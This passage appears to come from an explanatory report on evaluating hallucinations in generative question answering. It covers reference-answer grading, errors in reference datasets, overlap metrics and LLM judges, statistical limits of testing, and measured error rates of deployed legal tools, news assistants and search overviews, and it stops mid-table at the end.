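Ilia and Aziz's rule was reasonable because they needed a verdict on the main answer to study whether a model's confidence predicts that its answer is correct. The two researchers annotated the answers themselves and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 on one set of answers and 0.75 on another. But two people who follow the same rule will overlook the same false details, which raises their agreement, so these figures don't show that the annotators caught the hallucinations.

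The problem is smaller for GenQA than for systems that write several paragraphs, because a 14-token sentence has little room for extra claims.

### True answers without support

A grader who sees only the reference will also accept a correct answer that the generator produced from memory, as may have happened with Justin Bieber's date of birth in Muller and colleagues' system.

The answer contains no factual error but may be unsupported, so whether it counts as a miss depends on the definition of hallucination. The difference matters to a developer who wants to know how the system will handle questions about less famous people, because a generator that relies on memory will do well on Bieber but badly on them.

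Retrieved passages often lack the fact in question. Feng and colleagues used a program to search Wikipedia for answers to 998 quiz and search-engine questions, and for 212 of them the passages it found did not settle the answer. They collected the passages for grading, but a generator given the same passages would have had to abstain, guess or rely on memory for about a fifth of the questions. Comparing its answers with a reference would not have distinguished a lucky guess from a well-supported answer.

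### References that are wrong from the start

Muller and colleagues print three sample references from GEN-TyDiQA, and one is almost certainly false. It gives 23,515 as the number of people killed "in the river" at the Battle of Stones River.

American Battlefield Trust's *Stones River* gives these estimates:

| | Killed | Wounded | Missing or captured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 1,677 | 7,543 | 3,686 | 12,906 |
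| Confederate | 1,294 | 7,945 | 2,500 | 11,739 |
| Both | 2,971 | 15,488 | 6,186 | 24,645 |

The number in the reference is close to the total casualties and about eight times the number killed. The US National Park Service puts the casualties at 13,249 for the Union and 10,266 for the Confederates, which add up to exactly 23,515. Someone evidently took "casualties" to mean deaths. The phrase "in the river" probably comes from the name of the battle, though the armies fought mostly on land.

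An annotator who trusts this reference would accept "23,515 soldiers died" and reject "about 3,000 soldiers died". One bad reference produces a miss for every system that repeats its error and a false alarm for every system that gets the fact right. The workers who voted on each reference did not catch the error.

Another of the three samples is doubtful because it dates the end of the English Revolution, "also known as the English Civil War", to 1645, although the fighting continued until 1651. Three samples are far too few to estimate an error rate for 2,686 references, but they are a reason to audit them.

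Larger audits exist for other datasets. The makers of SimpleQA took more care than most. A second person answered each question independently, and the question stayed in only if both answers matched. The first person also had to link to a web page that supported the answer. Haas and colleagues nevertheless found incorrect and ambiguous references. Before checking the sources, they had removed near-duplicates and other unsuitable questions, which left 1,218 of the original 4,326. They measured how one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored after each further step:

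| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the source check | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Removed ambiguous questions and those with more than one sourced answer, and corrected some references | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Removed numerical questions whose sources differed by more than 5% | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Added acceptable ranges to numerical references | 1,073 | 58.4 |

(The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.)

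The source check removed 145 questions, or 12%, but this is not the share of SimpleQA references that are wrong. Some of the removed questions were ambiguous, and the count leaves out references that Haas and colleagues corrected and kept. In earlier steps they had also favored hard questions, often ones that three leading models had all been marked wrong on. Questions with wrong references are especially likely to be among these, because a correct answer to them is marked wrong. The full benchmark therefore probably has a smaller share of wrong references than the subset they checked.

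One model's score rose 4.4 points without any change to the model. The last 1.9 of those points came on the same questions, after Haas and colleagues changed only which numbers counted as correct. Competing models often differ by this much, so a leaderboard based on uncorrected references could easily rank two of them in the wrong order.

Feng and colleagues also audited the lists of reference answers for 52 questions from three older datasets. They found 38 lists acceptable and 11 partly wrong, and could not settle the other three. The audit is too small to estimate a general error rate, but it is consistent with the other evidence that reference errors are common enough to matter.

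### How often does each kind of error happen?

Feng and colleagues have the best data on the balance between false answers accepted and correct answers rejected. On 624 answers that people had labelled, an automatic judge given only the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, so 93% of its errors were wrong rejections. Most of these occurred where the reference list was incomplete.

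Feng and colleagues then turned to new data from EVOUNA, a collection of answers from five systems, including GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, to questions from Natural Questions and the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Each answer already has a label showing whether it agrees with the references. They drew 998 answers, split almost evenly between the two labels, and had 400 of them checked again. Two annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves, without using language models. A third settled their 44 disagreements.

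The 400 included every answer on which the automatic graders disagreed, so Feng and colleagues weighted the results to represent all 998. About 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were factually incorrect.

Suppose annotators use references to grade 1,000 answers, accept 700 and reject 300. This split is invented, but the two error rates are those from EVOUNA:

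| | Factually correct | Factually wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 672 | 28 | 700 |
| Rejected | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 762 | 238 | 1,000 |

The grading catches 210 of the 238 wrong answers, or 88%. It misses the other 28 and rejects 90 correct answers. The system's measured accuracy is 70%, but its true accuracy is about 76%.

That is a good result for references as a way to catch errors, but it depends on the system, because a small error rate among accepted answers matters more when nearly all answers are accepted. For example, if annotators accepted 900 answers and rejected 100, and the two rates stayed the same, they would miss 36 wrong answers and catch 70, which is only 66% of the wrong answers. The rates might well change with a better system.

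The 4% may also undercount hallucinations. The annotators rejected answers with a "material" factual error. Feng and colleagues' instructions for the automatic grader define this as a false statement about what the question asks. If the annotators understood the word the same way, the 4% leaves out false details about anything else, such as the founding date of Paris.

The annotators were unpaid colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers. One marked 113 answers incorrect and the other marked 88. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74 overall but only 0.50 on the answers that had divided the graders. The exact percentages could therefore shift, but only a very large change would make misses as common as false alarms.

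### What false alarms do to a system's confidence

False alarms lower a system's score, and they can also affect its design. Many systems attach a probability to each answer and withhold answers below a threshold. Developers use graded answers to choose among several rules for calculating that probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the grade (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better.

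Feng and colleagues show exactly how a grading error affects this choice. Let rules *a* and *b* give an answer the probabilities *p*ₐ and *p*_b. Let *Y* be the true grade and *s* the grade that the grader gives. The error then shifts the comparison between the two rules by

−2 × (*p*ₐ − *p*_b) × (*s* − *Y*)

A negative result favours rule *a*. In one of their cases, rule *a* gave a correct answer a probability of 0.72 and rule *b* gave it 1.00. Exact matching marked the answer wrong, so *s* − *Y* was −1 and the shift was −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, in favour of the less confident rule.

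Every false alarm works in this direction, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. An error has no effect if the two rules give the same probability, so the total damage depends on which answers the grader gets wrong as well as how many.

In one pilot, the rules for withholding answers that looked best under exact matching did worse than the model's stated confidence when people graded the same answers. With a threshold of 0.8, these rules withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the stated confidence did, and only 8 more wrong ones. The effect was much smaller on a second set of questions, where the data were consistent with no effect. Annotators with references raise fewer false alarms than exact matching does, so their errors would presumably do less harm.

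### Checking the rejected answers again

Feng and colleagues conclude that a grader should trust a match with a reference but look for other evidence when there is no match. They built an automatic grader, FactForm, on this principle.

FactForm begins with the question alone. A language model writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia, and a second step turns the results into a short factual note. The answer plays no part in the search, so a false claim in it can't steer the search toward pages that seem to confirm it. A judge model then compares the answer with the references and, if necessary, with the note. It records its findings in a fixed form, and a program converts them into a score:

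| Finding | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| The answer is less precise than the references, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.85 |
| The answer gives only some of the requested items, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.6 |
| The answer differs from the references, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.75, 0.5 or 0, depending on the judge's own knowledge |
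| The answer offers several candidates without choosing | 0.25 |
| There is no real answer | 0 |

A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter, even if the answer matches a reference. This result makes up 90% of the final score, and the judge's own estimate of whether the answer is correct makes up the other 10%. For a question about the largest city in Ohio, the answer "Columbus" did not match the reference "Cleveland", but the note supported it, and it scored 1.00.

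On the fresh EVOUNA answers, Feng and colleagues measured balanced error, the average of the error on wrong answers and the error on correct ones. FactForm reached 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders, a judge that had only the references and gave a simple yes or no. The breakdown is less flattering:

| | Error on wrong answers | Error on correct answers | Balanced error |
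|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with references only | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm cut the error on correct answers by more than half but nearly tripled the error on wrong ones. The evidence it adds to the reference can lead it to accept a wrong answer. In one case, the question asked which number on the Beaufort scale of wind strength corresponds to a gale. The reference was 8, and the system answered 9. FactForm accepted the answer because a loosely worded note described a gale as covering both forces.

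A simpler combination may be better for catching hallucinations. When Feng and colleagues gave the yes-or-no judge the factual note as well as the references, its balanced error fell to 0.095. Its error on correct answers was still 0.184, so its error on wrong answers was only about 0.006. FactForm's advantage also depends on the judge model. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than the reference-only judges' on the answers that all of them scored.

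A more radical solution is to replace fixed references with a web search for each answer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, tested this with a judge model that searches, summarizes the results and notes what is still missing for a fixed number of rounds, then gives a verdict. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this method agreed with human graders more closely than a reference-based GPT-4 judge did on AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions, but less closely on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The comparison puts the search method at a disadvantage, because the human graders had the references and marked answers as true if they aligned with them. If a search found a newer fact than the reference, a correct verdict would have counted as an error.

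Annotators could apply Feng and colleagues' principle without any of this software. In the example of 1,000 answers, they would look up the facts for the 300 that failed and could restore most of the 90 correct ones. But this wouldn't catch the 28 false answers among the 700 that passed. Checking every claim in a random sample of 100 accepted answers would turn up about four false ones, enough for a rough estimate of how many the references miss.

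## Can an automatic judge apply the reference in place of a person?

Grading an answer against a reference means comparing two short texts, a task that seems suited to a program and would cost much less than human grading. Muller and colleagues first tried two automatic scores, but dropped both because they did not match people's judgments of the answers. They then had to pay for about 60,000 human verdicts to grade 20,000 answers. Language models are much better at the comparison than those scores, but their verdicts also depend on what they learned in training about what is true.

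### Counting shared words

The two scores were BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference. BLEU counts shared runs of one to four words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

Suppose the reference is "The Harlow Bridge opened to traffic in 1934". Here are the scores, out of 100 and ignoring punctuation, for two invented answers:

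| Answer | True? | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harlow Bridge opened to traffic in 1931 | No | 84 | 88 |
| Cars first crossed it in 1934 | Yes | 0 | 29 |

The false answer shares 7 of its 8 single words with the reference, 6 of its 7 pairs, 5 of its 6 triples and 4 of its 5 runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root:

(7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4) = 0.5^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

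The true answer shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its product is zero. Many programs replace such zeros with small numbers, but the false answer would still score much higher. The year is the only word that matters here, and both scores give it the same weight as any other word.

Hsu and colleagues found the same problem in real systems. They trained five versions of GenQA and compared each with the system that only quotes sentences, using questions from WQA, an Amazon dataset of questions to a voice assistant:

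| Generator and training data | Accuracy compared with quoting | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| BART, Bing queries | +20.7% | 21.5 |
| T5, Bing queries | +19.9% | 20.2 |
| T5, both datasets mixed | +13.6% | 35.3 |
| T5, Bing queries and then WQA | +7.9% | 40.6 |
| T5, WQA | +5.3% | 40.8 |

BLEU's ranking is almost the reverse of the annotators'. The rank correlation is −0.9, where 1 means two lists have the same order and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A likely reason is that the version trained on WQA learned to write like WQA's own answers, which are sentences taken from web pages. That raised the overlap, but the annotators wanted answers that sounded natural as well as being true, so some of the mismatch is about style rather than facts.

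Muller and colleagues asked annotators to judge only whether an answer was correct, but human verdicts still correlated weakly with BLEU and ROUGE-L. For single answers in four languages, the rank correlation was never above 0.25 for either score. Across their five systems, the correlation between BLEU and human accuracy ranged from 0.4 in English to −0.9 in Japanese. (They report a correlation of 1.00 for ROUGE-L in Russian, but their own scores give 0.10, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) Five systems is a small sample, but BLEU clearly ranked two of them in the wrong order in Bengali. A system with a BLEU of 23.7 was right 76.5% of the time, while another with a BLEU of 35.2 was right 25.3% of the time.

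Overlap scores carry some information about accuracy. When Muller and colleagues replaced retrieved sentences with gold passages, BLEU, ROUGE-L and human accuracy all rose in each of ten comparisons. A developer who changes only the search step might therefore learn something from BLEU, but it is useless for deciding whether a particular answer contains a false date.

### Training a program on human verdicts

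Another approach is to train a program on answers that people have already marked right or wrong. AVA, which Vu and Moschitti developed in 2021, is a language model that takes the question, one reference and the answer, and returns a probability that the answer is correct. Its training data takes fairly little work to produce, because nobody has to write new answers for it.

*Learning Answer Generation using Supervision from Automatic Question Answering Evaluators* (Gabburo, Garg and colleagues, 2023) extends AVA into GAVA, which reads up to five references, including known wrong answers, each labeled as right or wrong. Having several right answers helps when a question has more than one, such as "Tell me a winner of the US Open?" The wrong answers give the model examples of what to reject.

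Several references should also help with different wordings of one fact. The paper's example pairs "Biden is 80 years old" with a sentence saying he has just entered the eighth decade of his life. But someone who turns 80 enters his ninth decade, so the sentences make different claims, and a good evaluator should not treat them as equivalent.

Gabburo and colleagues compared both evaluators with human verdicts on two public datasets. The figures are Pearson correlations, where 1 means that the score rises and falls exactly in line with the verdicts and 0 means no linear relation:

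| Answers graded | AVA | GAVA |
|---|---|---|
| GenQA answers, WikiQA | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| GenQA answers, TREC-QA | 0.647 | 0.671 |
| Quoted sentences, WikiQA | 0.632 | 0.676 |
| Quoted sentences, TREC-QA | 0.797 | 0.842 |

The extra references helped every time, but they helped least on generated answers, where hallucination is the concern. The gain on WikiQA was only 0.012, and without confidence intervals we can't tell whether it is real. A correlation of 0.69 means the score accounts for a little under half of the variation in the human verdicts, which is far better than BLEU does on single answers but still too weak to replace an annotator.

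GAVA looks much better at ranking whole systems. On 1,000 Bing questions, it ranked six versions of GenQA in the same order as people did. BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the human order, while BLEURT and BERTScore, which use language models to compare meaning, had negative correlations (−0.81 and −0.60). But five of the six versions had been trained with GAVA's help, so the test favored GAVA.

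On other data, GAVA's ranking of the versions matched people's less closely. For WQA, people preferred a version with 86.8% accuracy, while the version with the highest GAVA score had 79.6%. On questions from Alexa users, a version that people found 8.55% more accurate than the baseline got a GAVA score 1.48% lower. GAVA scores can't be read as accuracy figures either, since they averaged 0.50 on the WQA answers of which people accepted 87%. Gabburo and colleagues recommend human evaluation for safety-critical uses.

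### Giving a reference to a language model

Most developers now use a general-purpose language model as the judge. It needs instructions but no special training, and it can recognize that "Cars first crossed it in 1934" agrees with the reference. It can also grade without a reference, using information from its original training. This option is tempting because references cost money.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that works. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Six language models answered these questions and 40 others in mathematics and reasoning, and experts marked the 1,200 responses. They failed a response if any part of it was wrong.

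Judging the responses was not easy, even for experts with a reference. All three experts gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses, and Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% that stayed ambiguous. They then asked five of the models to judge the rest and measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa.

Every judge agreed with the experts more when given an expert's reference. A small model with a reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, could outperform the much larger GPT-4o without one. References helped because a judge without a correct one was reliable only on questions it could answer itself. When GPT-4o wrote its own references and used them to choose between two responses, its kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it could not answer. GPT-4o got nearly a third of the finance questions wrong.

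A judge tends to lack the same obscure facts as a similar generator, so it fails to catch hallucinations where the generator is most likely to produce them.

The quality of the reference also matters. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement with the experts depended on what the judge received:

| Reference given to the judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
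| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error are ±0.06 to ±0.08, so chance could explain the gap between the first two rows and the gap between an irrelevant reference and none. The drop for wrong references is much too large to be chance. A judge that followed a wrong reference completely would reject nearly every response, true or false, and its kappa would be close to 0. These judges came close to that, but they must sometimes have relied on their own knowledge instead.

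### Do references make judges more accurate or only more alike?

Muller and colleagues measured only how much their annotators agreed, but automatic judges have also been tested for accuracy. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models pick the better of two responses to an instruction, with and without a reference written by GPT-4o. With the reference, average agreement between pairs of judges rose from 76.61% to 81.37%, and accuracy (how often they picked the response people had preferred) rose from 73.7% to 79.1%.

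The two gains did not go together, though:

| Test set | Gain in agreement (points) | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural, ordinary instructions | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial, instructions with a tempting bad response | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| MTBench, conversations | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| InstruSum, summaries | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| HREF, mixed tasks | 7.7 | 7.3 |

The adversarial set, in which the worse response has the better tone or layout, had the smallest gain in agreement but nearly the largest in accuracy. Without a reference, many of the judges presumably chose the same worse response, which kept their agreement high. A developer who tracked only agreement would have concluded that references hardly mattered there. Agreement could be just as misleading with human annotators, many of whom may choose the same fluent but false answer.

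Pasting a reference into the instructions raised accuracy by only about two points in two earlier methods that Shi and colleagues reran. Accuracy rose more when the instructions specified how to use the reference, such as by checking facts and numbers against it. Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen 2.5 14B's fell slightly.

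Stronger judges may need better references. A researcher corrected 23 of the references that GPT-4o had written for the adversarial set, without seeing the responses being compared. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge then rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But all 23 came from cases that GPT-4o had previously misjudged, so correcting them could hardly have lowered its accuracy.

These results concern preferences, which reflect brevity and instruction-following as well as truth, so they are weaker evidence about factual grading than the finance study. But both support the main point that most judges do better with a good reference.

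### What happens when the judge disagrees with the reference?

A person grading against a reference usually knows less than the reference contains, but a language model often has its own answer to the question. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models to see whether they grade by the reference or by their own answer when the two conflict.

They took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a different answer. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what Iceland is made of. The judge then graded two sentences, one with the original answer and one with the new answer. A judge that followed its instructions would accept whichever sentence matched the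 reference it was given, even if that reference seemed odd.

With the original references, most judges were right well over 90% of the time. On science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A breakdown shows that the judges failed in different ways:

| Judge, with a false reference | Accepted the false answer that matched it | Accepted the true answer that did not |
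|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer. In effect, it accepted only those that agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen 2.5 72B relied on its own knowledge more often than on the reference, and GPT-5 followed its instructions almost exactly.

In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swap changed the reference answer from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The sentence under test also said Bing Russell. The judge wrote that the right answer was Shere Khan and that the sentence repeated the reference's error, then marked the sentence wrong.

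Lee and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Telling it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, because the reasoning gave it more opportunity to use information from its training. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop. Models trained to reason did better than others, at least at larger sizes. Qwen3 30B lost 49.3 points on the random swaps, while its reasoning version lost 13.8.

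Lee and colleagues call the weakness fundamental and say that larger models have it too. Their figures for GPT-5 suggest a narrower conclusion, that size alone doesn't help but something in newer models does.

### New facts and bad references

The conflict matters most when a reference is newer than the judge. In the men's World Cup example, the reference may name Spain as champions while the judge's older training data still points to Argentina. If the judge relies on its training data over the reference, it rejects the correct answer, "Spain". If it behaves like Qwen 2.5 72B, it may also accept "Argentina", an outdated claim that the reference should catch.

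There are two reasons to think this happens less often than the swaps suggest. First, one of the datasets labels its questions by how quickly the answers change, and the judges followed swapped references more readily on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones, probably because their knowledge of such facts is weaker. Second, a new champion is a more believable answer than Bing Russell, and believable swaps did less damage overall.

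The second reason comes from a further test by Lee and colleagues, who took the questions where a judge's own answer had differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. For GPT-5, these were 351 of 1,000 questions from a set of Google searches. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference, which they take as proof that the judges can follow instructions when the reference agrees with them. But the original references for these questions contradicted the judges, and the judges applied them about equally well. Genuine references may therefore cause much less trouble than planted ones, even when they contradict the judge.

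Following the reference helps only if the reference is right. The GEN-TyDiQA reference about Stones River reports casualties as deaths, and a judge that behaves like GPT-5 would make the same errors with it as an annotator who trusts it. A judge that behaves like GPT-4o would be safer here if its own estimate of the deaths was roughly right, because it would reject the false number despite the reference.

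Neither pattern suits every purpose, because a single verdict has to cover both whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference is believable. In the Mowgli example, the judge's reasoning contained the warning a developer would want, but the verdict "incorrect" counted the problem against the answer. A better design would have the judge report whether the answer matches the reference and separately record any doubt about the reference for a person to check. Lee and colleagues did not test such a design.

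None of the judges in these experiments dates from 2026, and the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is large enough that figures for older models are a poor guide to current ones. Feng and colleagues used a 2026 model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as a judge but did not swap its references. If the trend continues, judges will ignore references less often, so bad references will become a larger problem.

### The work that still needs people

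A current language model given a correct reference can probably take over most of the routine comparison for questions with one short answer. For GEN-TyDiQA, that would have saved most of the wages for grading, but not those for writing and checking the references.

People are still needed to prepare the references because a model that writes them passes its own errors on to the judge. MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, came with reference answers by GPT-4 for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked them by hand and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. A model can draft a reference, but someone has to check it against a source, and for finance questions that person has to know accounting.

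People also have to grade a sample of the answers themselves to find out how often the judge is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a judge's verdicts as the truth, and proposes building its error rates into the estimate of a system's accuracy. The simplest correction of this kind takes three numbers. Let *m* be the share of answers that the judge accepts, *r* the share of correct answers it accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts. The system's true accuracy is then

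*a* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers, 10% of wrong ones and 78% overall, the true accuracy is (0.78 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 80%. But if it actually accepts 30% of wrong answers, the true accuracy is about 74%. The human-graded sample used to measure these rates therefore has to resemble the answers the judge will grade. An error rate measured on easy questions will be too low for hard ones, since judges make more mistakes on questions they cannot answer. *Boundedly Bad Judges* includes a version of the correction that uses different error rates for different groups of answers.

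The sample also has to be fairly large. If people check 200 accepted answers and find 8 false ones, the best estimate is that 4% of accepted answers are false, but the data are consistent with anything from about 2% to 8%.

Corrections of this kind don't identify the individual errors. In the first example, 1,000 answers would include 200 wrong ones, and the judge would accept 20 of those. The developer would know that about 20 wrong answers had been accepted, but would still have to pay someone to find them.

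## What risk remains for users if only the evaluation improves?

In their ethics statement, Muller and colleagues mention problems common to large language models, such as social bias. They also say that a system like theirs could cause harm if the sentences it takes from web documents are unreliable or if its generator hallucinates during decoding.

The researchers let the system search only Wikipedia to deal with unreliable sentences. They consider Wikipedia far more reliable than unvetted web pages, although vandals can edit it. They did not change the model to deal with hallucination, and relied instead on the annotators' reference answers to expose false answers "during evaluation".

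Showing annotators a reference answer changes only the grade, not the answers users get. An annotator with a reference will reject the wrong birth date for Gregory of Tours, but the system will keep giving it to people who ask. Limiting the search to Wikipedia can change the answers users get, since it changes the text the generator receives, but it didn't help here because the date was correct for someone else.

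The statement is fair but limited. Muller and colleagues say openly that they did not change the model, and they promise only to catch errors in evaluation. Their main results are accuracy figures, which would be much less trustworthy if annotators had judged by plausibility. Because annotators had reference answers, readers have good reason to believe that the version that made the Gregory error was judged correct about two-thirds of the time in Japanese. But anyone using that version in Japanese would still get a bad answer about a third of the time.

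### How a measurement can prevent harm

Reference answers exist only for questions that someone has already answered. If a developer has a checked reference for a question, the system could return it instead of generating an answer. Generation is useful for all the other questions, which have no reference, and no annotator reads the generated answers before users do.

References are also scarce for the questions on which a generator is most likely to guess. GEN-TyDiQA leaves out questions that its passages did not answer. Users can't tell in advance which questions Wikipedia can answer, so they will ask some that it can't.

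The harm depends roughly on how many false answers users end up believing:

false answers believed = *N* × *h* × (1 − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of answers the system gives, *h* is the share that are false, and *c* is the share of false answers that users catch for themselves. Grading with reference answers gives a better estimate of *h*, but *N*, *h* and *c* stay the same unless someone acts on that estimate. Withholding the system lowers *N*, and blocking the topics it handles worst lowers both *N* and *h*. Retraining the system may lower *h*, and a good warning to users may raise *c*.

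Choosing between two versions of a system is the simplest such decision. In the Bengali case, where BLEU scored the worse of two versions higher, a developer who trusted the human grades instead would spare users about 510 wrong answers in every 1,000. This large benefit depends on the developer having a better version to choose.

Restricting topics is harder to get right. Google says it shows AI Overviews only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and withholds them on sensitive or fast-changing topics. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and got an overview for 13.7% of them, but only 7.5% of the political ones. Across 19 topics, they found no significant relation between how often overviews appeared and how well the cited pages supported them, though with so few topics they could have missed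 a moderate one.

The restriction is uneven across health searches. Overviews appeared for 26.6% of the trending health searches, but for 96.4% of the 3,611 longer health questions that Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google in September 2026 for *Does the Citation Matter?*

Withholding answers also has a downside, because users lose the correct ones and look elsewhere. The Decoder points out that Oumi's test of AI Overviews did not examine whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. Without that comparison, a developer can't tell from an error rate whether withholding the system would leave users better informed.

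### What a perfect test score leaves open

Suppose annotators check 300 answers, chosen at random, and find no hallucinations. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So a hallucination rate of about 1% is still compatible with the perfect score at 95% confidence. In a million answers, that would be about 10,000 hallucinations. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

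The limit is close to 3 divided by the number of answers checked, so each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many checks. At the wages Muller and colleagues paid, a new reference and three verdicts on one answer cost $1.55:

| Answers checked, no hallucination found | Highest rate still compatible | Hallucinations per million answers | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $465 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $4,650 |
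| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $46,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | $465,000 |

Even if a system scored perfectly on the 89 Bengali questions in GEN-TyDiQA, its true hallucination rate could still be 3.3%. All these limits hold only if annotators catch every hallucination, and they miss some even with reference answers.

They also assume that the test questions resemble the ones users ask. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions to four AI assistants. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A developer who tested only questions like the World Cup one would badly underestimate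 the problems with a system that people use to follow the news.

Test questions can also be harder than the ones users ask. OpenAI built SimpleQA from difficult questions, and Google objects that it does not represent what people search for. The best solution is to sample real users' questions, but most of those have no reference answer yet, so someone has to write one for each. The developer also has to repeat this work when the model or the questions change.

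### Error rates of systems in use

Published error rates often mix false answers with bad citations, as in the best-known study of legal research tools. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which a hurried lawyer could take as a promise about answers rather than links. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the LexisNexis tool and two from Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions registered in advance, and reviewed the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison.

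Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or falsely claimed that a source supported it. In a preliminary test, the LexisNexis tool applied an abortion-law standard from *Casey*, a case the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. A lawyer who looked up the bankruptcy rule would spot the error at once, but one who looked up *Casey* would find a real case and might not realise that it no longer applied.

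A system can also have a low hallucination rate and still not be very useful. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's, but more than 60% of its answers were refusals or lacked proper support. The LexisNexis tool was accurate on 65% of the questions and Westlaw's on 42%. These figures are for 2024 products, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

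The EBU study graded accuracy and sourcing separately. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters collected 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers and significant sourcing problems in 31%. The assistants were about equally accurate, with accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. But Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in 24% or fewer. Bad sourcing was therefore a poor guide to which assistant made more factual errors.

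Some of the errors were elementary. Weeks after the election of Pope Leo XIV, three assistants still named Francis as pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Still, what counts as a "significant problem" is a matter of judgment, and the broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences. The assistants also appear to be improving. In the BBC's figures, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the two rounds used different versions of the products.

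Another widely quoted figure covers only citations. Fortune (2025) reported a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% wrong overall, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. This is a bad result for anyone trying to trace a quotation, but the test didn't measure how often the tools' ordinary answers are false.

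Google's AI Overviews now have several independent measurements. Oumi published its own account of its study, by Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. It can be set beside the results for trending searches and health questions:

| Study | Overviews checked | False answers | Claims without support |
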